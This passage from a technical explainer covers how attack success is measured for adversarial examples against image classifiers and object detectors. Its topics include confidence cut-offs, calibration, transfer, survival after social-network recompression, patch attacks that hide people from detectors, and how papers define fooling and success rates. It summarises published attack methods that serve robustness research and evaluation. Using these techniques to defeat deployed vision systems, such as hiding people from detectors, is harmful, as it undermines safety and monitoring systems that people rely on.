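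can change the label. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides both the lead and $L$ by $T$, so $R$ stays the same. A defender could therefore lower an attack's score under a 50 percent rule just by raising the temperature, without protecting a single image.

Attackers can also deliberately change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes attacks that raise or lower confidence in this way.

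### Comparing two classifiers at the same cut-off

Because temperature matters this much, a shared 50 percent cut-off can be a stricter test on one classifier than on another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats differences in overall confidence as a confounder that can hide trends between models, so it studies predictions both with and without temperature scaling. The 2020 explainability paper goes further and calls rescaling necessary for any direct comparison of confidences between differently trained models.

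For attack research, the most important comparison is between standard classifiers and adversarially trained ones, which are trained on adversarial examples so that they resist them. Published measurements conflict on how adversarial training affects calibration.

Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured the calibration and robustness of the resulting models. Their signed calibration error is average confidence minus accuracy, so adding it to accuracy gives average confidence. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

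| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Confidence minus accuracy, in points | Average confidence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.95% | +4.70 | 97.7% | 0.28% |
| Label smoothing | 93.11% | −4.81 | 88.3% | 0.57% |
| Adversarial training | 86.99% | +7.63 | 94.6% | 61.88% |
| Lipschitz network with L = 1 | 63.14% | −23.02 | 40.1% | 47.45% |

The adversarially trained network is about three points less confident than the standard one but about six points less accurate, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by more. A network can therefore be both less confident and more overconfident than another, which may explain some of the disagreement in the literature.

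Label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 100 percent, allows a cleaner comparison with standard training. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, and the attacks defeat both almost completely, but their average confidences differ by more than nine percentage points. If that difference carries over to attacked images, a confidence cut-off would count fewer successes against the network with label smoothing, even though label smoothing offers no useful protection.

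The Lipschitz network is the extreme case. It labels 63 percent of unaltered images correctly with an average confidence of only 40 percent, so a 50 percent rule would probably reject many of its correct answers. An attack could give the target class a clearly higher confidence than any other class and still fail the cut-off. The network's accuracy under attack shows that it is much more robust than the standard one, but a count of successful attacks based on a 50 percent rule would reflect both its robustness and its low confidence.

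It is unclear from larger surveys whether adversarial training raises or lowers confidence relative to accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public ranking of defences, examined CIFAR-10 models trained to resist L∞ perturbations. Most were underconfident, with a best temperature below 1. Their average ECE was 21 percent, compared with 4 percent for a standard model. Rescaling the temperature narrowed the gap considerably but didn't close it. Adversarial examples would tend to reach a 50 percent cut-off less often on such models, which would make the defences look stronger than they are.

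Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust models from the same ranking with conventionally trained versions of the same architectures. The robust models were generally less confident, and their mean ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the conventional ones. Under the usual definition, an overconfident network that gets 93 percent of images right can have an ECE of at most 0.07, because its confidence can't exceed 100 percent. The 0.67 must therefore come from some difference in how they calculated the error, so it isn't comparable with the other figures here, and the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

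In the broadest study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) examined 326 ImageNet models and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. They also matched 11 adversarially trained models with standard counterparts. The adversarially trained models had a slightly higher calibration error (0.0068 compared with 0.0056), but the evidence for a real difference is weak (p between 0.1 and 0.2). Hesse and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used fewer and older models.

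In the same study, other design choices affected calibration much more. Vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to written class names, had a calibration error of 0.0337, compared with 0.0044 for the corresponding standard models. Using one cut-off for both types of model is therefore riskier than using it for a standard model and an adversarially trained one, at least on ImageNet.

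All these surveys measure how confident classifiers are in their predicted class, mostly on unaltered images. None of them directly measures how many targeted attacks make the target class the top prediction with less than 50 percent confidence, which also depends on the attack and where it stops. The surveys show that an evaluator can't assume 50 percent means the same thing on two networks, or predict which network the cut-off will favour just from knowing that one had adversarial training. Fitting a temperature for each model on ordinary held-out images would remove much of the difference in scale, but it wouldn't calibrate either model on adversarial images.

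### When checking the ranking is enough

An evaluator can test directly whether the target is the predicted class by comparing the target's logit with the largest of the others. The classifier has already computed all the logits, so the check takes almost no extra computation, and it gives the same answer at every temperature. Adding a 50 percent cut-off after this check gives no more information about the ranking and can only remove images that have already passed.

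The cut-off is useful when the confidences for the other classes are missing. A results file might list only the target's confidence for each image, or a paper might publish only a histogram of those values. The evaluator can then count the images above 50 percent and report that count as the minimum number of successes. An image with 35 percent remains undecided, since another class could have 40 percent.

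A partial list of classes can sometimes show that the target ranks first even when its confidence is below 50 percent. The target must rank first if its confidence is higher than that of every other listed class and higher than the total left for the unlisted classes. Suppose the target is mongoose, with 35 percent, while goose has 30 and albatross has 20. The unlisted classes share the remaining 15 percent, so none of them can score higher than mongoose, and the image is a top-1 targeted success. Many online classifiers return only their few highest-scoring classes, in order, so the evaluator only has to check whether the target is listed first.

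## Practical reasons to demand higher confidence

Comparing logits shows which class the attacked network ranks first for the exact image that the attack produced. In practice, the image or the network usually changes. Saving the image as a file rounds its pixel values, a website may compress it again, or the attacker may use it on a different network. An image that barely crossed the decision boundary may then cross back, which gives evaluators a reason to require extra confidence as a safety margin. But 50 percent is seldom the right margin, because an image can need far less to survive rounding and far more to fool a second network.

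### Rounding to whole pixel values

Saving an attacked image as an 8-bit file rounds each pixel value to a whole step, which moves it by up to half a step. Suppose rounding moves value $i$ by $r_i$ steps, and the target's lead in logits changes by $g_i$ for each step that value rises. For small changes, the total effect on the lead $m$ is roughly

$$\Delta m \approx \sum_i g_i r_i, \qquad |\Delta m| \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |g_i|$$

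The image keeps its target label if the lead is larger than the loss. The limit on the right applies only if every rounding error hurts the attack. If the errors are random, most of them cancel out.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that moving every value one step in the most helpful direction would change the lead by 5 logits, and that each value contributes equally. Rounding would then reduce the lead by 2.5 logits in the worst case, but random rounding errors would typically change it by only about 0.004. DeepFool's goose photograph had a lead of 0.0012 logits, so such errors would change its classification from albatross back to goose more than a third of the time. A lead of 0.1 logits would be practically safe from random rounding errors, and it corresponds to a confidence split of about 52 to 48 when two classes hold nearly all the confidence.

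For surviving rounding, the target class's lead over its strongest rival matters, not its level of confidence. An image with the target at 20 percent and the strongest rival at 10 is much safer than an equally sensitive image with the target at 51 percent and the rival at 48. A 50 percent cut-off would nevertheless count only the second image.

Rounding errors stop being random when the perturbation is very small. The pixel values in an ordinary source photograph are already whole numbers of steps, so if an attack moves every value by 0.4 of a step, rounding restores the original photograph exactly. This happens even if the classifier was 99 percent confident in the target, and only larger changes to the pixels would prevent it.

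Carlini and Wagner noticed that the effect of rounding depends on the size of the change. When the fast gradient sign method moves values by a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 steps, rounding rarely affects its success. Their own attacks made much smaller changes, so they had to account for rounding. Their pixel-by-pixel repair never failed in their tests, even with a required margin of zero. An attacker who knows the file format can therefore deal with rounding without requiring extra confidence.

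### Uploading to a social network

Recompression damages a perturbation more than rounding pixel values does. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, so faint patterns can disappear, along with any part of the perturbation that depended on them. Social networks also alter images in other ways. Facebook, for example, shrinks images larger than 2,048 pixels and applies an enhancement filter before compressing them.

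In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) uploaded adversarial images to Facebook and the Chinese platforms WeChat and QQ, downloaded them and classified them again. They counted any wrong label as a success, both before and after the upload. Because the platforms limit uploads, they used only 200 images for Facebook, 100 for WeChat and 50 for QQ. The table shows their results for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier.

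| Attack | Facebook, before and after | WeChat, before and after | QQ, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, zero margin | 100%, 12% | 100%, 22% | 100%, 20% |
| Fast gradient sign | 98.5%, 81.5% | 99%, 34% | 100%, 46% |
| Projected gradient descent | 98%, 45% | 100%, 20% | 100%, 8% |

The attacks used larger perturbations for WeChat and QQ than for Facebook, so the columns do not show which platform is harder to get through.

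The Carlini–Wagner attack loses most of its successes. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small disturbance returns them to the original class. The other two rows are harder to explain by confidence alone. Projected gradient descent took 40 steps and the fast gradient sign method took one, under the same limit on each pixel value. A longer search normally produces more confident errors, yet far fewer of the projected gradient descent images survived. They may have relied on finer patterns that the platforms removed, but the experiment did not test this.

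To see whether high-confidence images are more likely to survive being uploaded to Facebook, Liu and colleagues compared the average confidence after the upload for images that still fooled the classifier and images that had reverted to the correct label. They used 200 images made with a version of the fast gradient sign method that they had designed to withstand uploading.

| Network | Survivors: strongest wrong class | Survivors: correct class | Reverted: strongest wrong class | Reverted: correct class |
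|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 56.0% | 5.4% | 18.1% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.5% | 6.0% | 11.5% | 61.1% |
| Inception v3 | 80.2% | 3.4% | 7.5% | 85.7% |

Part of the gap follows from how the images were sorted, so it is weaker support for demanding confidence than it appears. A survivor is an image whose top class is wrong after the upload, and a reverted image is one whose top class is right. The wrong class would therefore have more confidence among survivors even if confidence before the upload made no difference. A fair test would record each image's confidence before the upload and check whether confident images survive more often.

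The average confidence scores are also evidence against a 50 percent cut-off. They were 56 and 52.5 percent on two of the networks, so many of the surviving images probably scored below 50 percent. The cut-off would exclude those images even though they had already survived the treatment that a high cut-off is supposed to help them survive.

Facebook also changed some photographs less than others during the upload. On VGG-19, the average squared change was 22.2 for survivors and 30.1 for reverted images, although on ResNet-50 the two were almost equal (22.5 and 22.7). Such differences between photographs would prevent confidence before the upload from fully predicting survival.

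Liu and colleagues also found a more direct way to make images survive. They trained a network $G$ to imitate what a platform does to a picture, then searched for an image $x'$ that fools the classifier both as it stands and after the imitation. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

$$c\,D(x, x') + \lambda f(x') + (1-\lambda) f(G(x'))$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the source image $x$, and $f$ is a penalty that falls as a wrong class's logit rises relative to the correct class's. The constant $c$ sets the weight on keeping the change small, and $\lambda$ balances the penalties for the two versions of the image. They kept the required margin at zero. On VGG-19, the share of images that still fooled the classifier after Facebook processed them rose from 12 to 70 percent, while the average perturbation barely changed (an L2 size of 0.601 compared with 0.591). On Inception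 v3, the share rose from 26.5 to 88 percent.

So two sets of images can have the same required margin and nearly the same perturbation size, yet survive at very different rates. The advantage is partly specific to the platform, however. Of the images designed for Facebook, 37.5 percent still worked after WeChat and 46.5 percent after QQ, compared with 16.5 and 12 percent for the ordinary attack. On ResNet-50, further processing reduced the improved images' success rate from 70.5 percent after Facebook to 21.5 percent after another round of JPEG compression at quality 75, and to 19.5 percent after a filter that reduces the number of brightness levels.

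One of the filters meant to remove adversarial patterns instead raised the success rate of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner images from 19 to 34.5 percent, perhaps because the filtering itself caused mistakes. An evaluator can check for this by applying the same processing to unaltered photographs and counting how many the classifier then gets wrong. If an attack has to survive an upload, testing some adversarial images on the platform alongside unaltered photographs is more informative than setting a confidence cut-off beforehand.

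### Fooling a different network

An attacker often can't inspect the target network. They can instead attack a substitute trained for the same task and hope that the resulting images also fool the target, an effect researchers call transfer. The two networks will have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so an image that has just crossed the substitute's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's.

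A larger margin leaves more room for disagreement. If the target leads by $m_A$ logits on the substitute and $m_B$ on the real network, then

$$m_B \ge m_A - |m_A - m_B|$$

The image is certain to transfer if its lead on the substitute is larger than the difference between that lead and its lead on the target model. But the difference can grow as the attack moves the image further from the source. If it does, requiring a larger lead on the substitute may help little or not at all.

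In 2016, Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence images to test defensive distillation, which had appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. They raised κ, the required margin, when attacking an ordinary network, then gave the resulting images to a distilled one. The images transferred, so an attacker could get past the defence without attacking the distilled network directly. Carlini and Wagner proposed this as a general test and argued that any new defence should be shown to stop transfer.

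Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, measured how transfer changes as the margin rises. They studied image-forensics networks that detect whether a picture has undergone median filtering (a kind of smoothing), resizing or added noise. They attacked these networks to get manipulated pictures classified as originals, continuing each attack until the wrong class's logit exceeded the correct class's by a chosen margin. They then tested 500 attacked images on another network that differed from the attacked one in its design, its training photographs or both.

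In the example below, the adversarial images were made by attacking VGGnet, a general-purpose design, and then tested on BSnet, a smaller network built for forensics. Both networks detect median filtering. With only two classes, a lead of $c$ logits gives a confidence of exactly $1/(1+e^{-c})$.

| Required lead in logits | Minimum confidence on VGGnet | Carlini–Wagner images that fool BSnet | Projected gradient descent images that fool BSnet |
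|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 50.6% | 55.0% |
| 12.5 | 99.9996% | 70.1% | 79.0% |
| 13 | 99.9998% | 91.2% | 94.6% |

Images with higher margins transfer better, but a percentage cut-off would miss most of this pattern. Essentially every image in the table passes a 50 percent cut-off. Every image in the last three rows passes a 99.9 percent cut-off, even though transfer of the Carlini–Wagner images ranges from 51 to 91 percent across those rows. An evaluator using confidence to predict transfer should record the margin in logits, because the softmax compresses large differences in margin into the last few decimal places of the confidence.

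No single margin works for every network. When Li and colleagues attacked BSnet instead and tested the images on BC+net, a deeper forensic network, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a margin of 100 to reach 83.6 percent transfer on the same task. They chose a different range of margins for each attacked network because the typical size of the logits varies so much between networks.

They also let the perturbation grow with the margin. In the table's Carlini–Wagner column, the average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 69.1 decibels in the first row to 48.1 in the last, which means the typical change to a pixel value rose from about a tenth of a brightness step to about a whole step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger perturbation and not from confidence itself.

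A high margin can help adversarial examples transfer, but it isn't the only way to get transfer, or always the best one. DI²-FGSM, which has no required margin, repeatedly takes small gradient steps and randomly resizes and pads the image along the way, so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on one view of the image. In the median-filtering test above, it reached 86.8 percent transfer at 41.4 decibels. A plain attack with similar small steps and a margin of 13 reached 96.4 percent with a slightly smaller change (42.5 decibels). On resizing, with BSnet as the attacked network and BC+net as the new one, DI²-FGSM did better, reaching 87.6 percent compared with 83.8 percent for the plain attack with a margin of 100, at about the same signal-to-noise ratio.

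In the same resizing test, higher confidence eventually stopped helping. The Carlini–Wagner images transferred 82.4 percent of the time at a margin of 50, 85.2 percent at 80 and 80.4 percent at 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images moved so far that they crossed BC+net's boundary a second time and returned to the correct class, while BSnet still misclassified them. The drop is small, 24 images out of 500, but it shows that a more confident image is not always more likely to transfer.

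Reversing the two networks made transfer much harder. Images made on BC+net fooled BSnet at most 2 percent of the time with no margin, and raising the margin increased this only to around 20 percent before the images became too distorted. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to nearly vanished gradients, which gave the attack little information about how to change the image. In another resizing test, where the networks differed in both design and training photographs, a margin of 400 logits raised transfer of the Carlini–Wagner images from 0.8 percent to only 17 percent, although projected gradient descent reached 40 percent. For median filtering, a margin of 100 raised the Carlini–Wagner attack's transfer between the same two designs from zero to 78 percent.

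These networks classify small greyscale patches into two classes, so the numbers may not apply to ImageNet classifiers. Still, Carlini and Wagner's result with distillation also suggests that images just past the boundary are a poor choice for testing transfer. An evaluator can generate images at several margins and test each set on the other network. If the question is only whether the original classifier can be fooled, requiring a high margin would discard valid successes.

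### Systems that reject uncertain predictions

Some systems act on a prediction only if the classifier is confident enough. A photo service might label a picture automatically if confidence is at least 60 percent and send everything else to a person. If an attack makes the classifier label a goose "mongoose" with 55 percent confidence, the service won't apply the wrong label. The evaluator should therefore use the system's cut-off when counting successes. A 50 percent cut-off would inflate the fooling rate by including images that the service would send to a person.

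Adding a confidence threshold to an ordinary classifier offers little protection, because an attacker can look for errors the classifier makes with high confidence. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) let ordinary networks reject uncertain images and then attacked them. Even after rejection, the error rate was 99.9 percent on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 100 percent on CIFAR-10.

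Their defence trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from its source. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to give an attacked image its correct label with full confidence. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training instead uses a mixture of the correct label and an even split among all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_{\text{correct}} + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

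Here $y_{\text{correct}}$ gives all the confidence to the correct class, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the budget used in training. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, which makes the target confidence fall quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, an image whose perturbation uses a tenth of the budget has a training target of 41 percent for the correct class and 6.5 percent for each of the others. At half the budget, the target is split almost evenly among the classes. Stutz and colleagues hope the network will also have low confidence on larger perturbations and other kinds that were not used in training, so that the system can reject them.

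Stutz and colleagues set the defence's rejection threshold using only unaltered images, requiring that at least 99 percent of the correctly classified ones be accepted. On SVHN, this gave a threshold of about 0.6 for their network. A threshold chosen this way reflects how many correct predictions the operator is willing to reject, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to make a particular attack look weaker.

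They then measured the confidence-thresholded error. If $c(x)$ is the highest confidence for image $x$, $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $\tau$ is the threshold, the error over test images $x_n$ with correct labels $y_n$ is

$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of } n \text{ for which some } x'_n \text{ has } c(x'_n) \ge \tau \text{ and } f(x'_n) \ne y_n}{\text{number of } n \text{ for which some } x'_n \text{ has } c(x'_n) \ge \tau}$$

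Here $x'_n$ is any version of $x_n$ that the perturbation budget allows. The numerator counts the images that some permitted change can turn into an accepted error. The denominator counts the images that have a permitted version that passes the threshold, with any label. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs have a permitted version that passes, and 30 have one that passes with the wrong label. The error is 30 out of 90, or 33 percent. At a threshold of zero, every image passes and the formula gives the ordinary error under attack.

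An attack that stops at the decision boundary would make this defence look excellent, because the system would reject most of the images. Stutz and colleagues therefore wrote attacks that maximise the confidence of the strongest wrong class. Their version of projected gradient descent takes a step only if it raises that confidence, and otherwise tries a smaller one. They ran seven kinds of attack with many starting points and kept the most confident adversarial version of each image.

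Testing the new defence with only one attack run would have made it look much stronger than it was. On SVHN, the most successful single run produced an error of 23.6 percent, but combining all the runs raised it to 39.1 percent. For standard adversarial training, the error rose less, from 52.1 to 56 percent.

The next table compares results after rejection for the two kinds of training. Both trained models only on the perturbations in the first row, and lower numbers are better for the defence.

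| Permitted change | SVHN, standard adversarial training | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ up to 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞ up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Up to 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

The defence helps mainly against kinds of perturbation that the network did not see in training. On CIFAR-10, it does slightly worse on the kind seen in training and fails almost completely when the L∞ budget doubles. All of these error rates are lower bounds, since a stronger attack could find more errors. The same people designed the defence and the attacks, and successful attacks from an independent team could raise them further.

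The measure also assumes that rejecting an image is harmless. If someone attacks the photo service to flood its human reviewers with work, every rejected image is a success for the attacker. Confidence-thresholded error wouldn't count those images as errors, so for that kind of attack, the evaluator should count the images that the system accepted before the attack and rejected afterwards.

### When a stricter threshold helps the attacker

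An attacker who wants to hide something may also aim for low confidence. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence. It discards boxes below a threshold, so an attack can hide a person by pushing the person's confidence below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes this easier. If an adversarial patch lowers a person's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector still reports the person at a threshold of 0.3 but misses them at 0.5.

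Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained such patches against eleven models and added them digitally to the centre of each person in the test photographs. A patch can hide a person just by covering part of the body, so they first put a plain grey patch in the same place and kept only the images in which the model still found the person. Their conditional attack success rate is the share of these images in which the adversarial patch made the model fail.

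For YOLO11s, a small object detector, the rate was 78.3 percent at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The detector reported no person in 72.8 percent of the images and put the box in the wrong place in another 5.5 percent. The threshold directly affects the first kind of failure, because a box with confidence just below 0.5 counts as no box.

In an invented example with five people, the confidences are 95, 90, 85, 80 and 60 percent with the grey patch. With the adversarial patch, they fall to 5, 20, 40, 75 and 8 percent.

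| Detection threshold | People missed with the adversarial patch | People found with the grey patch | Of those, missed with the adversarial patch | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Raising the threshold on a fixed set of boxes can only remove boxes, so the number of people missed never falls. The conditional rate, however, can fall, as in the last row. At 0.7, the detector no longer finds the fifth person even with the grey patch, so that person drops out of the calculation.

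The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between detectors. Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for those that detect objects a user describes in words, because people usually run them at those settings. YOLO-World, in the second group, failed on only 18.2 percent of images. Some of its advantage over YOLO11s could come from the lower threshold, although confidence scores from different detectors may not be comparable even at equal thresholds.

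Requiring the predicted box to match the true box more closely also favours the attacker. Liang and colleagues normally accepted a box if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. When they raised this threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the conditional success rate against Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, rose from 20.1 to 95.6 percent. The model always returned a box, so the whole increase came from boxes that no longer met the threshold.

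A cautious evaluator should therefore lower the detection threshold when testing an attack that hides people, although they would raise it for an attack that has to produce a confident wrong label. A person who is hidden only at a threshold of 0.7 may be detected again if the operator lowers it, whereas one who stays hidden at 0.1 evades even a system that reports very uncertain boxes.

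## Fooling rates and success rates

One test can give several rates, because papers divide by different sets of images and differ on whether an image that the model misclassified before the attack can count as a success. Papers also use the names for these rates inconsistently.

### Five rates and their formulas

Suppose a test has $N$ images. For image $n$, let $x_n$ be the source image, $x'_n$ the attacked version and $y_n$ the correct label. Let $f(x)$ be the class the classifier predicts for an image $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

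The fooling rate comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who wanted to know how many images a single pattern affects. It is the share of all images whose label changes:

$$\text{Fooling rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{1}[f(x'_n) \ne f(x_n)]$$

The correct label doesn't appear in this formula, so an evaluator can compute the fooling rate on photographs that nobody has labelled.

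The second rate is success among images first classified correctly:

$$\text{Success among correct} = \frac{\sum_n \mathbb{1}[f(x_n) = y_n \text{ and } f(x'_n) \ne y_n]}{\sum_n \mathbb{1}[f(x_n) = y_n]}$$

The error rate under attack is the share of all images with a wrong label after the attack, whatever their label was before. Accuracy under attack is the remainder:

$$\text{Error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{1}[f(x'_n) \ne y_n], \qquad \text{Accuracy} = 1 - \text{Error}$$

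For a targeted attack, let $A$ be the set of images the evaluator counts and $t_n$ the target class for image $n$:

$$\text{Targeted success rate} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{n \in A} \mathbb{1}[f(x'_n) = t_n]$$

A stricter success rule, such as a confidence cut-off, changes the numerator of a rate and leaves the denominator alone.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly. An untargeted attack then has these effects:

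| Label before the attack | Label after the attack | Images | Label changed? | Wrong afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Correct | Correct | 200 | No | No |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Correct | 20 | Yes | No |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 80 | No | Yes |

The label changes on 720 images, so the fooling rate is 72 percent. The attack causes an error on 600 of the 800 images that were classified correctly at first, so the success rate on those images is 75 percent. After the attack, 780 images have a wrong label, so the error rate is 78 percent and the accuracy is 22 percent.

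The first two rates differ only because of the 200 images that were wrong from the start. If $a$ is the accuracy before the attack, $s$ the success among correct images and $w$ the share of initially wrong images whose label changes, then

$$\text{Fooling rate} = a\,s + (1-a)\,w$$

In this example, the fooling rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. It differs from $s$ by at most $1-a$, so the gap is negligible for a classifier that is nearly always right but can be large for a weak one.

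### Choosing the denominator

The error rate measures how often the system is wrong while someone is attacking it, which is what an operator needs to know. It is less useful for judging the attack, because it includes mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio input of models that also take pictures and text, leaves out those mistakes for this reason. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers a success rate to accuracy under attack when comparing models whose ordinary accuracy differs.

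Accuracy under attack also depends on how good the attack was. *RobustBlack* defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. No attack tries them all, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

Some evaluators attack only the images that the classifier originally got right. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does this but calculates accuracy under attack over the whole test set. In the invented example, the 20 images corrected by chance would then stay misclassified, and accuracy would be 20 percent instead of 22.

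Those corrections also make success rates estimated from published accuracies too low. The natural estimate is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, which in the example gives (80 − 22) / 80, or 72.5 percent. The true figure is 75 percent, and the 2.5-point difference is the 20 corrected images divided by 800. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured this error because only the altered images were available for some attacks, so their success rates had to be estimated from accuracy figures. Across 36 models and 19 attacks for which both the original and altered images were available, the estimate was on average 3.09 points too low.

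For targeted attacks, papers differ on whether to count images that already belong to the target class. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) leaves them out of the targeted fooling rate, while *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) defines the rate over all images. Suppose the target is albatross, 100 of the 1,000 images really show an albatross, and the classifier returns that label for 460 attacked images, including 90 of the real albatrosses. The rate over all images is 46 percent. Without the real albatrosses, it is 370 out of 900, or 41 percent. The choice hardly matters on ImageNet, because the target is only one of a thousand equally common classes.

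Measuring transfer to a second network adds another condition. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts only images that both networks first label correctly and that fool the first network after the attack, then measures the share of these that also fool the second. Suppose 560 of 1,000 images meet these conditions and 280 of them fool the second network. The transfer rate is 50 percent, while dividing by all 1,000 images would give 28 percent. If a weaker attack left only 280 images that met the conditions, and 140 of them fooled the second network, the transfer rate would still be 50 percent, but dividing by all images would give 14 percent. Dividing by all images mixes how well the images transfer with how well the attack worked on the first network.

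### One name for several rates

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack on classifiers that identify military vehicles in radar images. The attacker places metal corner reflectors on and around a vehicle so that the classifier mislabels it. *SAIPAS* cites the universal-perturbation paper for the term "fooling rate", but its formula counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. It also uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" interchangeably. In the invented example, the usual formulas for these three would give 72, 75 and 78 percent.

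The mix-up has little effect on the paper's results. The main classifier has a test accuracy of 99.6 percent, so if it was about as accurate on the attacked images before the attack, the two versions of the fooling rate differ by at most about 0.4 points. The main figure, 69.1 percent with four reflectors, would be nearly the same under the original definition. This figure is an average over vehicle classes, with each class weighted equally however many images it has. For a classifier with 60 percent accuracy, the same mix-up could change the fooling rate by up to 40 points.

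Conversely, *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) uses the original fooling-rate formula but calls the result the attack success rate. Cinà and colleagues use that term for the error under attack.

| Work | Name it uses | What it divides | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Fooling rate | Changed labels by all images | 72% |
| Warnecke and Rieck | Attack success rate | Changed labels by all images | 72% |
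| Lemeire and colleagues | Fooling rate | New errors by images first correct | 75% |
| *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* | Attack success rate | New errors by images first correct | 75% |
| Cinà and colleagues | Attack success rate | All errors by all images | 78% |

The original meaning of "fooling rate" is still in use. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), for example, defines it as the proportion of samples whose label changes. Readers have to check the formula because the name and citation are not enough to tell which rate a paper reports.

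### The original universal-perturbation results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each universal perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images. Their algorithm takes the images one at a time. If the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, it uses DeepFool to find a small extra change that would, adds this change to the perturbation and brings the result back within the size limit. The algorithm stops when the fooling rate on the 10,000 images passes a chosen level. The researchers then added the finished perturbation to 50,000 validation images that were not used to build it.

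| Network | Fooling rate, L2 limit of 2,000 | Fooling rate, L∞ limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Both limits are for pixel values from 0 to 255, and the L2 limit is about 4 percent of the average length of an image vector. The fooling rates on the training images were within 2.4 percentage points of those in the table, so the patterns work about as well on new photographs.

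Random noise of the same size as an attack would also change some labels. On CaffeNet, random patterns at the L2 limit changed the label of 10 percent of the images, compared with about 85 percent for the universal perturbation. In a similar check by Lemeire and colleagues, randomly placed reflectors fooled the radar classifier 7.4 percent of the time. Without such a baseline, a reader can't tell how much of a low fooling rate is due to the attack's design.

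A universal perturbation also changes labels on networks other than the one it came from, though less often. The VGG-19 pattern had fooling rates between 53.6 and 73.5 percent on the other five networks, and the GoogLeNet pattern between 39.2 and 46.2 percent. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports lower transfer rates for the original method. With AlexNet as the attacked network, the fooling rate was 84.3 percent on AlexNet and 22 to 39 percent on four others. An average that includes the attacked network overstates how well an attack transfers. The paper's five-network average for the original method is 42.8 percent, but it falls to 32.4 percent without AlexNet. The average for the paper's own method falls from 64.3 to 56.0 percent.

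### Why a rate needs its perturbation budget

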